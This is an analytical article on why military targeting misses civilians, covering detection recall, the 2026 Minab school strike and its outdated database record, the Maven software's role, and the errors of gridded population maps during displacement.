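# Undetected civilians in military targeting: sensor coverage, population data and what reviewers cannot see

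## What a reviewer sees and what a system can miss

In military targeting, an undetected civilian is one who is at or near the site of an attack without the attacking force knowing it. Planners learn who is at a site from aerial video, satellite images, intercepted communications, informants, maps and databases, and increasingly from software that searches this material. Any of these can miss someone. A false negative occurs when a system fails to report a person or object that is present. A false positive is a report of something that is not there.

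False positives are much easier to find than false negatives because the system marks a location for each one. A reviewer can look there and see that what looked like a crouching person is a bush. When the system misses a person, nobody knows to look. It is hard to say how often such misses lead to deaths. CNA, a US research organisation, has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in recent wars. According to CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, however, the people who decided on the attack had not expected to harm any civilians in most of the cases it reviewed.

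### From collection to approval

A target nomination is a proposal, made by people or software, that a force attack a place or person. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) describes the usual US process. Analysts collect intelligence on a possible target in an electronic folder. Once the folder meets a set standard, the target becomes a candidate. The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and the doctrine reserves it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may also have a civilian use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. A board checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may shoot). Staff match weapons to the target and carry out collateral damage estimation (CDE), the procedure for predicting civilian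 harm, and a commander decides whether to approve the attack. A separate no-strike list names protected places, such as schools and hospitals, which the force may not attack unless their status changes.

Reviewing a planned target took six to eight weeks during the battle for Mosul, according to Lane and Shiotani (2019) in *Opportunities to strengthen military policies and practices to reduce civilian harm*. Targets that emerge during an operation usually have to be reviewed within a day, often without the formal approval process, according to CNA.

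A reviewer is anyone who checks a nomination before approval, whether an analyst who vets it, a lawyer on the board or the commander. Reviewers work largely from the folder. Lane and Shiotani recommend that every piece of intelligence in it carry an assessment of confidence, so that the person deciding knows how much risk they are taking. This is sensible and helps with the intelligence in the folder, but there is no entry to assess for a family that nobody knew about.

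Militaries now use software at several of these points. The US military's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, whose lead developer is Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. On that day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each potential target they find. Software can do most of the work of counting the people in an image. Analysts review the labels, and from the same interface a user can compare the available aircraft, order the strike and watch the result.

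The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS holds that the platform can speed up decisions without losing rigour, since people still validate the labels. A July 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with a similar assurance from Admiral Brad Cooper: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements may well be true, but analysts validate labels only on what the software found, and the people it missed are not marked with a yellow box.

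### Precision and recall

Suppose 60 people are at a site and the system reports 45. Of those 45 reports, 43 correspond to real people and 2 are false positives. The system missed the other 17 people at the site, who are false negatives.

- Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct: 43 / 45, or 96%.
- Recall is the share of the people actually present that a system detects: 43 / 60, or 72%.

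A reviewer can check each of the 45 reports, identify the two bad ones, and calculate precision. If there were 45,000 reports, the reviewer could estimate precision from a random sample. Either way, the reviewer needs only the system's output and a way to check the items in it. The reviewer cannot calculate recall from the output alone, because its denominator is the number of people present, and the 17 people the system missed do not appear in the output.

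In the table below, the screen and its 45 reports stay the same, and only the number of people at the site changes.

| People present | People missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0 | 96% | 100% |
| 60 | 17 | 96% | 72% |
| 120 | 77 | 96% | 36% |
| 215 | 172 | 96% | 20% |

The reviewer cannot tell which row applies. If a system reports nobody, its precision is 0 / 0, which is undefined, and a site with 60 undetected people looks the same as an empty one. This is a realistic case. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) analysed more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and found that the military had repeatedly judged a target area to be free of civilians when it was not, often after scanning it for a few seconds.

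Measuring recall requires a count of the people present that does not depend on the system. Rewatching the same video can provide only part of that count. If a second analyst rewatches it and spots 5 of the 17 people the system missed, the known total rises to 48 and recall appears to be 43 / 48, or 90%. True recall is 43 / 60, or 72%, because the other 12 people were indoors, where the video could not show them. In a trial, the organisers can know the true total because they placed the people there themselves, but nobody knows it before a real attack. Any recall figure that reaches a reviewer therefore comes from other places and other days, and is reliable only to the extent that those places resemble the site of the planned attack.

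After a strike, people on the ground can sometimes identify civilian casualties that were missed from the air. The Intercept (2020) describes an unpublished Defense Department study of strikes in Afghanistan. In 90% of the cases it analysed, the first damage assessments from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later identified. This is a very poor result for aerial assessment, but ground forces presumably did not investigate strikes at random, so it is not a miss rate for air strikes in general.

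### Four ways of going unseen

The 17 people in the example could have dropped out of view for different reasons. The files that Hathaway and Khan studied contain a real case of each.

- A roof or other cover hides the person. In March 2017 a US strike on two snipers on a rooftop in west Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed at least 101 civilians who were sheltering on the lower floors, unknown to the officer who approved it.
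- The person is outside the sensor footprint, which is the area a sensor can observe at a given moment. For one supposed headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, that same month, the military had a single minute of footage from before and after the strike, too little to establish who was in the area.
- The data leave the person out or misdescribe the place. The planners of a June 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, expected no civilian deaths, unaware that displaced people were living around the industrial district, and as many as 70 civilians died.
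- A sensor records the person and nobody notices. In video of a November 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, an "unknown heavy object" that someone was dragging into a building proved on review to be a small person, probably a child.

A check that works for one of these failures may do nothing for another. A second person watching the video might have noticed the child in Ramadi, but could not have found the families in the Mosul basement. Finding people under a roof requires another source, or watching long enough to see who goes in and out (the military calls this record a pattern of life). If a file describes a building wrongly, hours of drone footage won't correct it unless somebody compares the two.

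Real cases can involve more than one kind of failure. At Tabqa, the military looked too briefly and also relied on an old description. The review that criticised the Tabqa footage also covered a nearby "weapons factory". The intelligence on that building was ten and twenty-eight months old and showed that it had been a bakery and food distribution centre.

Sensors cover a limited time as well as a limited area. CNA describes cases in which no civilians were present when staff made the estimate, but people later moved into the area unobserved. The US estimation procedure, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), excludes transient civilians. These are people who pass through an area and whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. The document also calls collateral damage estimates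 "perishable" and warns commanders not to treat them as ground truth.

In other cases, someone did notice civilians. Hathaway and Khan describe a hospital in Mosul that the military had taken off a restricted list because it believed civilians had left. A week before the strike, images showed children at the building. The planners decided that attacking at night would address the risk, and the later assessment found that at least four civilians had died. It is unclear whether this was a failure of detection, since the images had shown the children, but the planners then relied on an assumption about where people would be at night instead of checking again.

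### Misidentification and non-detection

CNA uses the term "misidentification" for mistaking a civilian for a combatant. This happened in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, which killed an aid worker after analysts mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. CNA has a separate category, "unanticipated presence", for civilians whom the force did not observe until after the attack, including people inside buildings or vehicles that no sensor could see into.

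In the invented example, suppose the system labels 3 of the 43 people it found as fighters when they are shopkeepers. Recall is still 72%, because the system did find them. A reviewer can look at those three, ask what evidence supports the label and reject it. The 17 people the system missed get no such check, because the reviewer does not know they exist. The problem of undetected civilians concerns people like these 17, and it involves misidentification only where one error contributes to the other.

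Confusing the two has had practical consequences. Between 2006 and 2008, US and international forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. CNA's explanation is that the measures were designed for cases where civilians were near a valid target, while in about half of the incidents the supposed target was itself civilian. It is just as possible to make the reverse mistake and rely on training people to tell farmers from fighters, which does not protect an undetected family in a cellar.

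How common each error is depends a good deal on who does the counting. For Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, reporters visited strike sites in Iraq and Syria and compared what they found with the military's files. Hathaway and Khan give the results:

| | Share of cases in the military's files | Share of cases at sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
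| Misidentification | 4% | 17% |
| Failure to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% |

At the visited sites, failure to detect civilians played a part in nearly three-quarters of all civilian deaths and injuries. Reporters visited only sites they could locate and reach, so these shares may not hold for the whole air war. They are also far from CNA's "about half" for misidentification, though that figure comes from Afghanistan and an analysis not limited to air strikes. It seems fairly safe to conclude that site visits turn up both errors more often than the files do, as one would expect if the files rest mostly on the same sensors that missed people in the first place.

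Both errors can also occur in one strike. In September 2015 the US-led coalition bombed two homes in Mosul that it believed were an Islamic State coordination centre, killing four civilians. The evidence included up to seven men outside the villa, some of whom opened and closed a gate for cars. The analysts saw no weapons, but did not find that odd because the group tended to hide them. They also saw no women or household activity, which they took as a sign that no family lived there. The military's own review concluded that more video might have shown both. The failure to detect some of the residents helped to turn the others into targets. The reviewers could not check the footage for what the analysts had overlooked, because an equipment error had left no recording.

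## Checking that the record of a site is current: the Minab school strike

US intelligence agencies keep records of fixed sites around the world, and planners who want to strike a building usually start from one of these records. The main collection is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Each record has an identifying number, coordinates and a numeric category code for the type of facility, such as a naval base or a school. The DIA is behind schedule in moving to a newer system called MARS, according to the technology site The Decoder.

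The 2015 instruction that sets out collateral damage estimation also covers the no-strike list. The instruction puts schools in the more sensitive of two protected categories, along with hospitals and places of worship. Each regional command keeps the list for its own area, and US Central Command (CENTCOM) keeps the one that covers Iran. Intelligence agencies, military units, other government departments and aid organisations can nominate places for the list, and analysts have to verify what each place is and where it is located.

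When a building in a military compound becomes a school, someone has to give it a separate record with the code for a school and add it to the no-strike list. Until then, the building keeps the compound's code. The no-strike list therefore has its own recall problem, because a reviewer can check every entry on it, but a school that nobody has entered looks the same as a building that needs no protection.

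Later checks may not catch the mistake. Vetting is optional, and nobody has an obvious reason to request it for a site coded as a naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, points out that a military lawyer working from the same code would not find the error either. The analysis interprets US doctrine as requiring officers to review all the available intelligence instead of accepting a code inherited from a database. It also cites the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which was reportedly caused by an outdated map.

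### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on a block that it shared with the navy of the Revolutionary Guard. The school building originally belonged to the naval base. It is not clear exactly when the school opened, according to The New York Times (2026), but satellite images show roughly when the two sites separated:

- 2013: The building and the base are in one compound.
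- 2016: A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance.
- 2017: The last of the new walls and separate entrances appear to be complete.
- 2018: The school has brightly painted walls, a football pitch, playground markings and rows for assembly.

The first two dates come from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The others come from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, as summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Just Security adds that workers had removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances, that the walls were blue and pink, and that the school had been online for years and appeared in open mapping data. This part of the account is reliable because anyone can obtain the images and check them.

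Human Rights Watch (2026) places the school on the interior border of the Revolutionary Guard compound, so someone glancing at an image of the whole block could have mistaken it for another military building. A closer look should have been enough to show that it was a school. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran called it "clearly identifiable" and found no evidence of military use.

According to Bloomberg's investigation, an analyst spotted the changes in 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. More than six years later, the school still had the naval base's code. One of CNN's sources, according to The New Arab, described what is probably the same episode, saying that another surveillance tool had detected the site's new layout but the information did not reach the database. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. When Bloomberg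 asked the DIA about the flaws, a spokesperson did not address them directly and instead pointed to what they described as the assigned analysts' thorough work.

### The warnings and the strike

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting adds that the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets and called for them to re-verify old intelligence. Analysts could not update everything before the attacks began.

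The missiles hit on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, while classes were in session. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, according to Just Security. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not have.

The accounts differ on what happened inside the school. Just Security reports three missiles. It says that after the first, the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called parents to collect them, and that the second missile hit that room. The UN mission found that two missiles hit the school, a short time apart. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the second missile struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Erfan, however, writes that the only survivors inside the school were a few children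 in the prayer room. The UN mission and Just Security agree that the second missile killed children who had moved to another part of the building after the first.

The mission also found that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". The military therefore hit the building it had aimed at, but had misidentified it. It also failed to detect the people inside, and the misidentification probably helped to cause that failure. As Just Security notes, an officer who sincerely believed that this was an unoccupied military facility might have expected very little harm to civilians.

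President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that the targeting data were out of date. A formal investigation followed. By mid-September the administration had still not directly accepted blame, according to an Associated Press report carried in Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

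### How many people died

The published tolls range from about 150 to 182. The most detailed is the Minab prosecutor's final count, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives an early figure.

| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
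| Minab prosecutor | 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child | Crust News |
| UN fact-finding mission | At least 156 | YAC News |
| Public radio, March 2026 | At least 165 civilians | Michigan Public |
| Iranian state media | 168 people, most of them children | Naharnet |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people | Cohen |
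| Arms Control Association, May 2026 | Over 170, mostly students | Klare |
| Bloomberg | At least 123 children | Erfan |

The two versions of the state media figure cannot both be right unless the count changed. OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) also gives 168 as a total that includes teachers and staff. The prosecutor's 120 pupils and Bloomberg's 123 children are close to each other and far below 168, so it seems likely that somebody mistook a total for a count of children. The prosecutor's 156 is probably the best figure available. The UN mission gives the same number as a minimum, but it may have taken it from the prosecutor, in which case it is not independent confirmation.

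### What the Pentagon's inquiry reportedly found

An officer from outside CENTCOM led the formal investigation and submitted findings in April 2026. CENTCOM kept them, and as of early July nobody had ordered the in-depth damage assessment that normally follows a notable strike. Senators asked for the findings that month. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. Most of what is publicly known about the inquiry's conclusions therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

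Those officials described outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and an overreliance on AI under time pressure. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blamed AI, which goes further than his summary. His newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, so his account needs checking against others. Crust News, which is also hostile, describes Bloomberg's October article in similar terms (flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI) but does not mention the staff cuts.

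Erfan reports that, on Hegseth's orders in 2025 and 2026, the Pentagon dismantled most of its civilian-harm units and cut their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The old team might not have saved the school. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so ten people would have had more than 100 targets each to review, probably within days. They could have done more good in the years before the war, by comparing the records for Iran with recent images when nobody was waiting for a target list. But the wrong code went uncorrected from about 2016, and for much of that time the Pentagon had more civilian-harm staff than it did in 2026. The cuts removed a chance to find an error that already existed.

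The pace of targeting was itself a problem. Staff used to need hours to build and vet a list of proposed targets, but with the Maven software they needed only minutes. If comparing one site with a recent image takes an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 1,000 hours, or 50 hours for each person in a targeting cell of 20, the size that a US Army corps used in its exercises with Maven. That is a lot of work for the last days before a war, but possible for a military that had kept records on these sites for years. The pressure continued after the first day, and CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

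Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. Palantir, Maven's lead developer, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Disclaiming responsibility for the data is reasonable, since the DIA maintains the record. But if the personnel thought Maven was checking for old intelligence and Palantir thought this was the military's job, possibly nobody was doing it.

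After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This sounds like the check that the personnel believed they already had. It would not necessarily have found the 2019 note, because the analyst had put it in an unconnected system. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automated cross-check against public sources such as Google Maps, with people reviewing whatever it flags. That would have had a good chance of identifying the school, which was in open mapping data.

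### Which explanation fits

The information seems to have been available. Commercial images showed the fence, the football pitch and the painted walls, and the school had a presence online. If the reports of the 2019 note are correct, the information was also in the US intelligence system. But the database that military planners used did not have a correct entry for the site.

The unconnected note helps explain why that entry was still wrong in 2026, but not why nobody looked at the building again before firing. A recent image would have been enough for that check, even without the note.

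CNN's account of the bypassed warnings fills this gap, and it is the most damaging explanation because it involves a decision by senior commanders. The evidence for it is weaker than the satellite evidence, because it comes from three anonymous sources and readers can't easily tell whether they have an interest in blaming commanders. A US official described to CNN a broader failure that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The two accounts are compatible, since commanders could have ignored a warning about a record that others had neglected for a decade.

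According to CNN's sources, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. A real naval base with an old file could have carried the same alert. If hundreds of Iranian sites carried it, a commander might have regarded it as routine. That would make the decision easier to understand, but re-verifying the site was still the obvious remedy and would very probably have worked.

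Bloomberg's account of Maven describes the opposite situation, in which people expected a warning and none appeared. They presumably concluded that the file was sound. But software may raise no flag because it checked a record and found nothing wrong, or because it never checked the record. A reviewer cannot tell which happened unless the screen shows whether the record was checked.

If the targeting platform was already displaying alerts about old intelligence, as CNN's sources said, it is odd that personnel were relying on Maven to raise one, as Bloomberg reported. The alerts may have been in a database and not carried over into Maven, or commanders may have seen them when the staff who prepared the targets did not. The platform CNN's sources described may also have been Maven itself, since CSIS lists target management among Maven's functions. In that case, one of the accounts is probably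 wrong or incomplete. The inquiry's report could settle this, if the Pentagon publishes it.

The accounts that blame AI and those that blame people are more compatible than they appear. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. The wrong code does seem to have been a human failure, and it predated Maven's use in this war. Bloomberg's later reporting concerns the people who trusted the software to catch such a failure. Just Security also raises the concern that a tool like Maven can make an old error look more reliable by presenting it as fresh analysis.

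According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, and had not sufficiently verified it. This claim does not fit well with any of the above, and neither CNN's reporting nor the summaries of Bloomberg's mention such a commander. If the mission is right, someone had a recent reason to take an interest in this particular block, so an old category code cannot be the whole explanation, and the failure to look at the building would be harder to excuse.

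## Population maps and their errors in war and displacement

A correct record would have shown that the building in Minab was a school, but not how many people were in it. Aid agencies and researchers who cannot go to an area to count its people often use a gridded population dataset, a map that divides land into cells, usually between 30 metres and 1 kilometre across, and gives an estimated number of people for each.

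It is unclear how far militaries rely on public population maps. In *LandScan Global 30 Arcsecond Annual Global Gridded Population Datasets*, Lebakula, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe their map, LandScan Global, as the US federal government's dataset of choice. They list national security and counterterrorism among its uses, but not the planning of strikes. The US casualty-estimation procedure uses a table of population densities, and Israel has used phone data to estimate how many people remained in parts of Gaza. The public maps are worth studying because outsiders have tested them, and because any estimate that combines an old count with the size or type of a building is likely to have similar errors.

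### Spreading a census over cells

Most of the maps are "top-down". The producer takes the census total for an administrative area, such as a district, and gives each cell a weight according to how many people are likely to be there. The calculation is then:

people in a cell = district total × (weight of the cell ÷ sum of the weights of all cells in the district)

The cells always add up to the district total, so the total looks right even when wrong weights put people in the wrong cells.

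Producers differ in how they set the weights. *GHS-POP R2023A* (Schiavina, Freire and colleagues, 2026), a European Commission map, uses the amount and type of building that satellites detect in each cell. Meta's *High Resolution Population Density Maps* use software that picks out individual buildings in satellite images. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, adds night-time lights, roads, land cover and slope. Its machine-learning model, described in *Global Demographic Data* (2025), learns how these features relate to population density across whole administrative areas, then predicts a density for each cell. If a country has too few areas to learn from, WorldPop trains the model on a similar country. For LandScan Global, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States adjusts the previous year's map using building counts, then compares the result with recent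 satellite images and corrects it by hand.

"Bottom-up" maps start from recent counts in a sample of small areas. A model estimates how density there relates to settlement type and other features, then predicts the population everywhere else. *Gridded population survey sampling* gives Afghanistan and Sierra Leone as examples. Bottom-up maps don't rely on an old census, but they require local counts, which are difficult to carry out in a war. Top-down maps remain the usual choice. In March 2026 the mapping programme GRID3 released estimates for sub-Saharan Africa that WorldPop had made with its global method, and referred users to more advanced estimates only for Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (GRID3, 2026).

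Most of the main maps count people where they live, but LandScan shows an "ambient" population, which is an average over the whole day. The table includes a finer version, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *LandScan Mosaic Annual Global Ambient Population Time Series* (2026).

| Map | Cell size | Updates | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | About 100 m | Yearly estimates for 2015–2030 | Where they live |
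| LandScan Global | About 1 km | Yearly | Average over 24 hours |
| LandScan Mosaic | About 90 m | Yearly estimates for 1975–2024 | Average over the day |
| GHS-POP | 100 m and 1 km | Five-year steps for 1975–2030, with irregular releases | Where they live |
| Meta | About 30 m | No stated cycle | Where they live, from census data |

Suppose a school has 240 pupils who attend for six hours a day. A map of where people live should show none of them at the school, since they sleep elsewhere. A perfectly accurate map of the average population over 24 hours would show 240 × 6 / 24, or 60. Neither figure is close to the 240 pupils in the building during lessons.

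### When half a district flees

Suppose a census counted 12,000 people in a district with 3,000 buildings, and a map producer divides them among the map's cells by number of buildings, so each building adds 4 people to its cell. Fighting then reaches the east of the district, and all 6,000 people who live there flee to four schools in the west.

| Cells | Number of cells | Buildings in each | People in each, on the map | People in each, after the flight |
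|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 30 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| West, no school | 37 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| West, with a school | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1,520 |

The map still has the right total for the district, but it shows 200 people in each of 30 cells that are now empty, and 20 in each of the four cells with schools, which now hold 1,520 people each. Anyone who used the map to find the least populated part of the district would pick those four cells.

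New satellite images would correct only part of this. If shelling destroyed every building in the east and the producer removed them from the map, the formula would divide the same 12,000 people among the 1,500 remaining buildings, or 8 for each. The eastern cells would correctly fall to zero. The western cells without a school would rise to 320, twice the true number, and the school cells would rise to only 40. If the families had fled to a different district, both district totals would also be wrong.

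WorldPop says in its release notes that census data may not include sudden displacement by conflict, and that its maps do not account for later displacement of this kind or for seasonal movement between areas.

### Old counts with new dates

Ukraine last held a full census in 2001, Syria and Yemen in 2004, Sudan in 2008 and the Palestinian territories in 2017. Afghanistan began one in 1979 and never finished it. At the end of 2026, even the Palestinian count is nine years old, and Ukraine's is about 25.

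WorldPop publishes a population estimate for every year to 2030 by projecting older counts forward and scaling them to the United Nations' national totals, so a map labelled 2026 may start from a count made many years earlier. For countries in conflict, or with no census for more than a decade, WorldPop mostly uses projections from the US Census Bureau or population figures that the UN compiles for humanitarian work. It acknowledges that these bring "substantial uncertainties". WorldPop's *Global 2 launch Sep 2025* (2025) adds that projections are especially uncertain below the national level.

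LandScan's analysts try to correct for war by hand. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they changed the population totals for some areas using media reports, and altered individual cells using satellite images and records of damage. They also cut the population of Aghdam, an abandoned city in Azerbaijan that the input data had treated as inhabited. These corrections are sensible, but the analysts produce only one map a year, with 1-kilometre cells, and it is hard to tell from a satellite image whether a school is full or empty.

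The building data are also incomplete. Lebakula and colleagues report that Microsoft and Google put the recall of their building-detection software at about 70%, and that Oak Ridge's software reached just over 71% in Taizz, a city in Yemen. The software therefore misses nearly three buildings in ten. A map that relies on it may assign the residents of a missed building to neighbouring buildings or to another village.

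### Tests against dams and slums

Testing a population map requires an independent count, as measuring recall does, but such counts are rare for small areas. Lebakula and colleagues say this makes LandScan's exact accuracy difficult to report.

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, found an ingenious substitute. When a government builds a large dam, it has to resettle the people whose homes the reservoir will flood, and dam authorities report how many they moved. The researchers took 307 reservoirs in 35 countries and added up the people that five maps had placed inside each outline, five to nine years before the dam's completion. They raised these totals by 23% because the outlines tended to be too small. All five maps still fell far short of the reported numbers:

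- WorldPop: 53% too low
- Gridded Population of the World: 65% too low
- GRUMP: 67% too low
- LandScan: 68% too low
- GHS-POP: 84% too low

The test covers only maps for 1975 to 2010, and the results improved over time. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010, so current maps may well be better.

Some newspapers took the study to mean that the world might have billions of uncounted people. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted*, objected to that reading and to parts of the method. They argue that land purchases can begin decades before a dam opens, so some residents may have left before the date of the map. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had tried an earlier set of map years and found similar results, which partly answers this objection, though not for the slowest projects. Koebe and colleagues also point out that 203 of the 307 sites were in China.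 Without them, GRUMP's shortfall drops from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's rises from 53% to 71%. The finding that the maps were too low still holds, but their ranking does not look reliable.

Several of the maps' producers also replied. According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, the differences between the datasets largely disappear when the comparison includes land up to 5 kilometres beyond each reservoir. Models also often assume that lakes and rivers never change. A producer who used a recent map of lakes to estimate the population of 2000 would put nobody in a valley flooded by a reservoir after that year. This could explain much of the shortfall, and it means 53% is not a general error rate for villages. In November 2026, Láng-Ritter's team added a note to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population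 missing from global estimates, says study*, accepting that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

The critics seem to be right about the world's population, but their defence is much less useful to someone checking a single site. If the map puts a village 5 kilometres away, it doesn't show the village where it actually stands. War also destroys settlements, and the producers acknowledge that their building data usually track growth and are poor at capturing settlements that have been "dismantled, destroyed, or flooded".

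Population maps also do badly in slums, for a different reason. In *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level*, Thomson, Leasure and colleagues (2022) placed invented households at real building locations in the region around Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, so that they would know the true population of every cell. They then made 32 maps with the method WorldPop used at the time. Some maps used a perfect census, while others used one that was up to 15 years old or missed as many as 60% of slum households.

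Even with a perfect census, population estimates for slum cells 300 metres across were on average about 350 to 500 people too low. The model was trained on average densities over large areas, which were all lower than the densities in the slums. Using an older or less complete census made surprisingly little difference to the errors in cells. But this result comes from a city growing in peacetime, and it would be unwise to apply it to a city that half the residents had fled.

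The maps put between 12.5% and 20.8% of the population in uninhabited cells when the cells were 100 metres wide, but only 0.1% to 0.2% when they were 1 kilometre wide, because most of the misplaced people were close to their real homes. WorldPop has since added building outlines and now places people only in settled cells. This should remove many of these errors, but it would not by itself correct the underestimates in slums.

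Censuses also often miss people who live in real slums. In the published undercounts that Thomson and colleagues collected, censuses missed an average of 46% of people in slums, 6% in other urban areas and 7% in the countryside. They also cite a comparison with field counts in Kenyan and Nigerian slums, in which WorldPop's map showed 11% of the residents and the best map showed less than 40%. Displacement camps are also crowded, recent and informal, so it is reasonable to expect large underestimates there too, although none of these tests took place in a war.

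### Tracking people who have moved

Humanitarian organisations count displaced people directly where they can. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre publishes how many people flee during each year and how many are still displaced at the end of it. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) uses these figures, along with monthly ones from 2019 onwards. Both sets are national totals, so they can't be used to tell how many displaced people are in a particular town.

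The Displacement Tracking Matrix, a monitoring system used by aid workers, is more detailed. *Walking Through Complex Spatial Patterns of Climate and Conflict-Induced Displacements* (2025) analyses 20,220 of its entries for Somalia, which give places of origin and destination, dates of travel, and the numbers of men, women and children. Children made up 44% of the displaced people. Such records could have identified the crowded schools in the invented district if someone had reached them and reported the arrivals. They are likely to miss people who shelter with relatives or are in places too dangerous for staff to visit, and they do not count those who never left home.

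Phone data can provide faster estimates. For Ukraine in 2022, *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (2025) combined GPS locations from mobile phones with pre-war population data. The population data are necessary because only some residents have a phone in the dataset. If 500 phones represented 10,000 residents of an area before the war, each phone would represent 20 people. If 300 of those phones then left, the simplest estimate would be that 6,000 people had gone and 4,000 remained.

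This estimate assumes that people without a phone in the data leave at the same rate as everyone else. Older people are less likely to own a smartphone and may be less able to travel. If they stayed, more than 4,000 people would still be in the area, and the estimate would be too low where the danger was greatest. Young children rarely have phones either, and they were a large share of the displaced in Somalia. If a phone has no power or signal, its owner may have left or may be sitting in a cellar. Counts of active social-media accounts have similar weaknesses and also omit anyone without an account.

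The Ukraine study gives estimates for much smaller areas and shorter periods than the traditional sources do. But it calls for high-quality data, such as population registers, to check such estimates against. Without such data, it is hard to know how large the errors are.

Satellites can at least keep building maps up to date. *TEMPO* (2025) estimates building density and height worldwide for every quarter from early 2018 to mid-2025, in cells about 38 metres across. This could help producers of population maps notice a new settlement or a flattened neighbourhood within months instead of years. It would not reveal that people had abandoned an intact street or moved into a school, because the buildings would look the same.

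### From a district to one building

Population maps are useful for planning vaccinations, food deliveries and disaster relief over large areas. In the invented district, an aid agency that ordered food for 12,000 people would have ordered the right amount, even though half of them had moved. It would need local information to deliver the food to the right places. Adding neighbouring cells together partly cancels out their errors, which is why the Windhoek maps placed so few people in empty cells at 1 kilometre.

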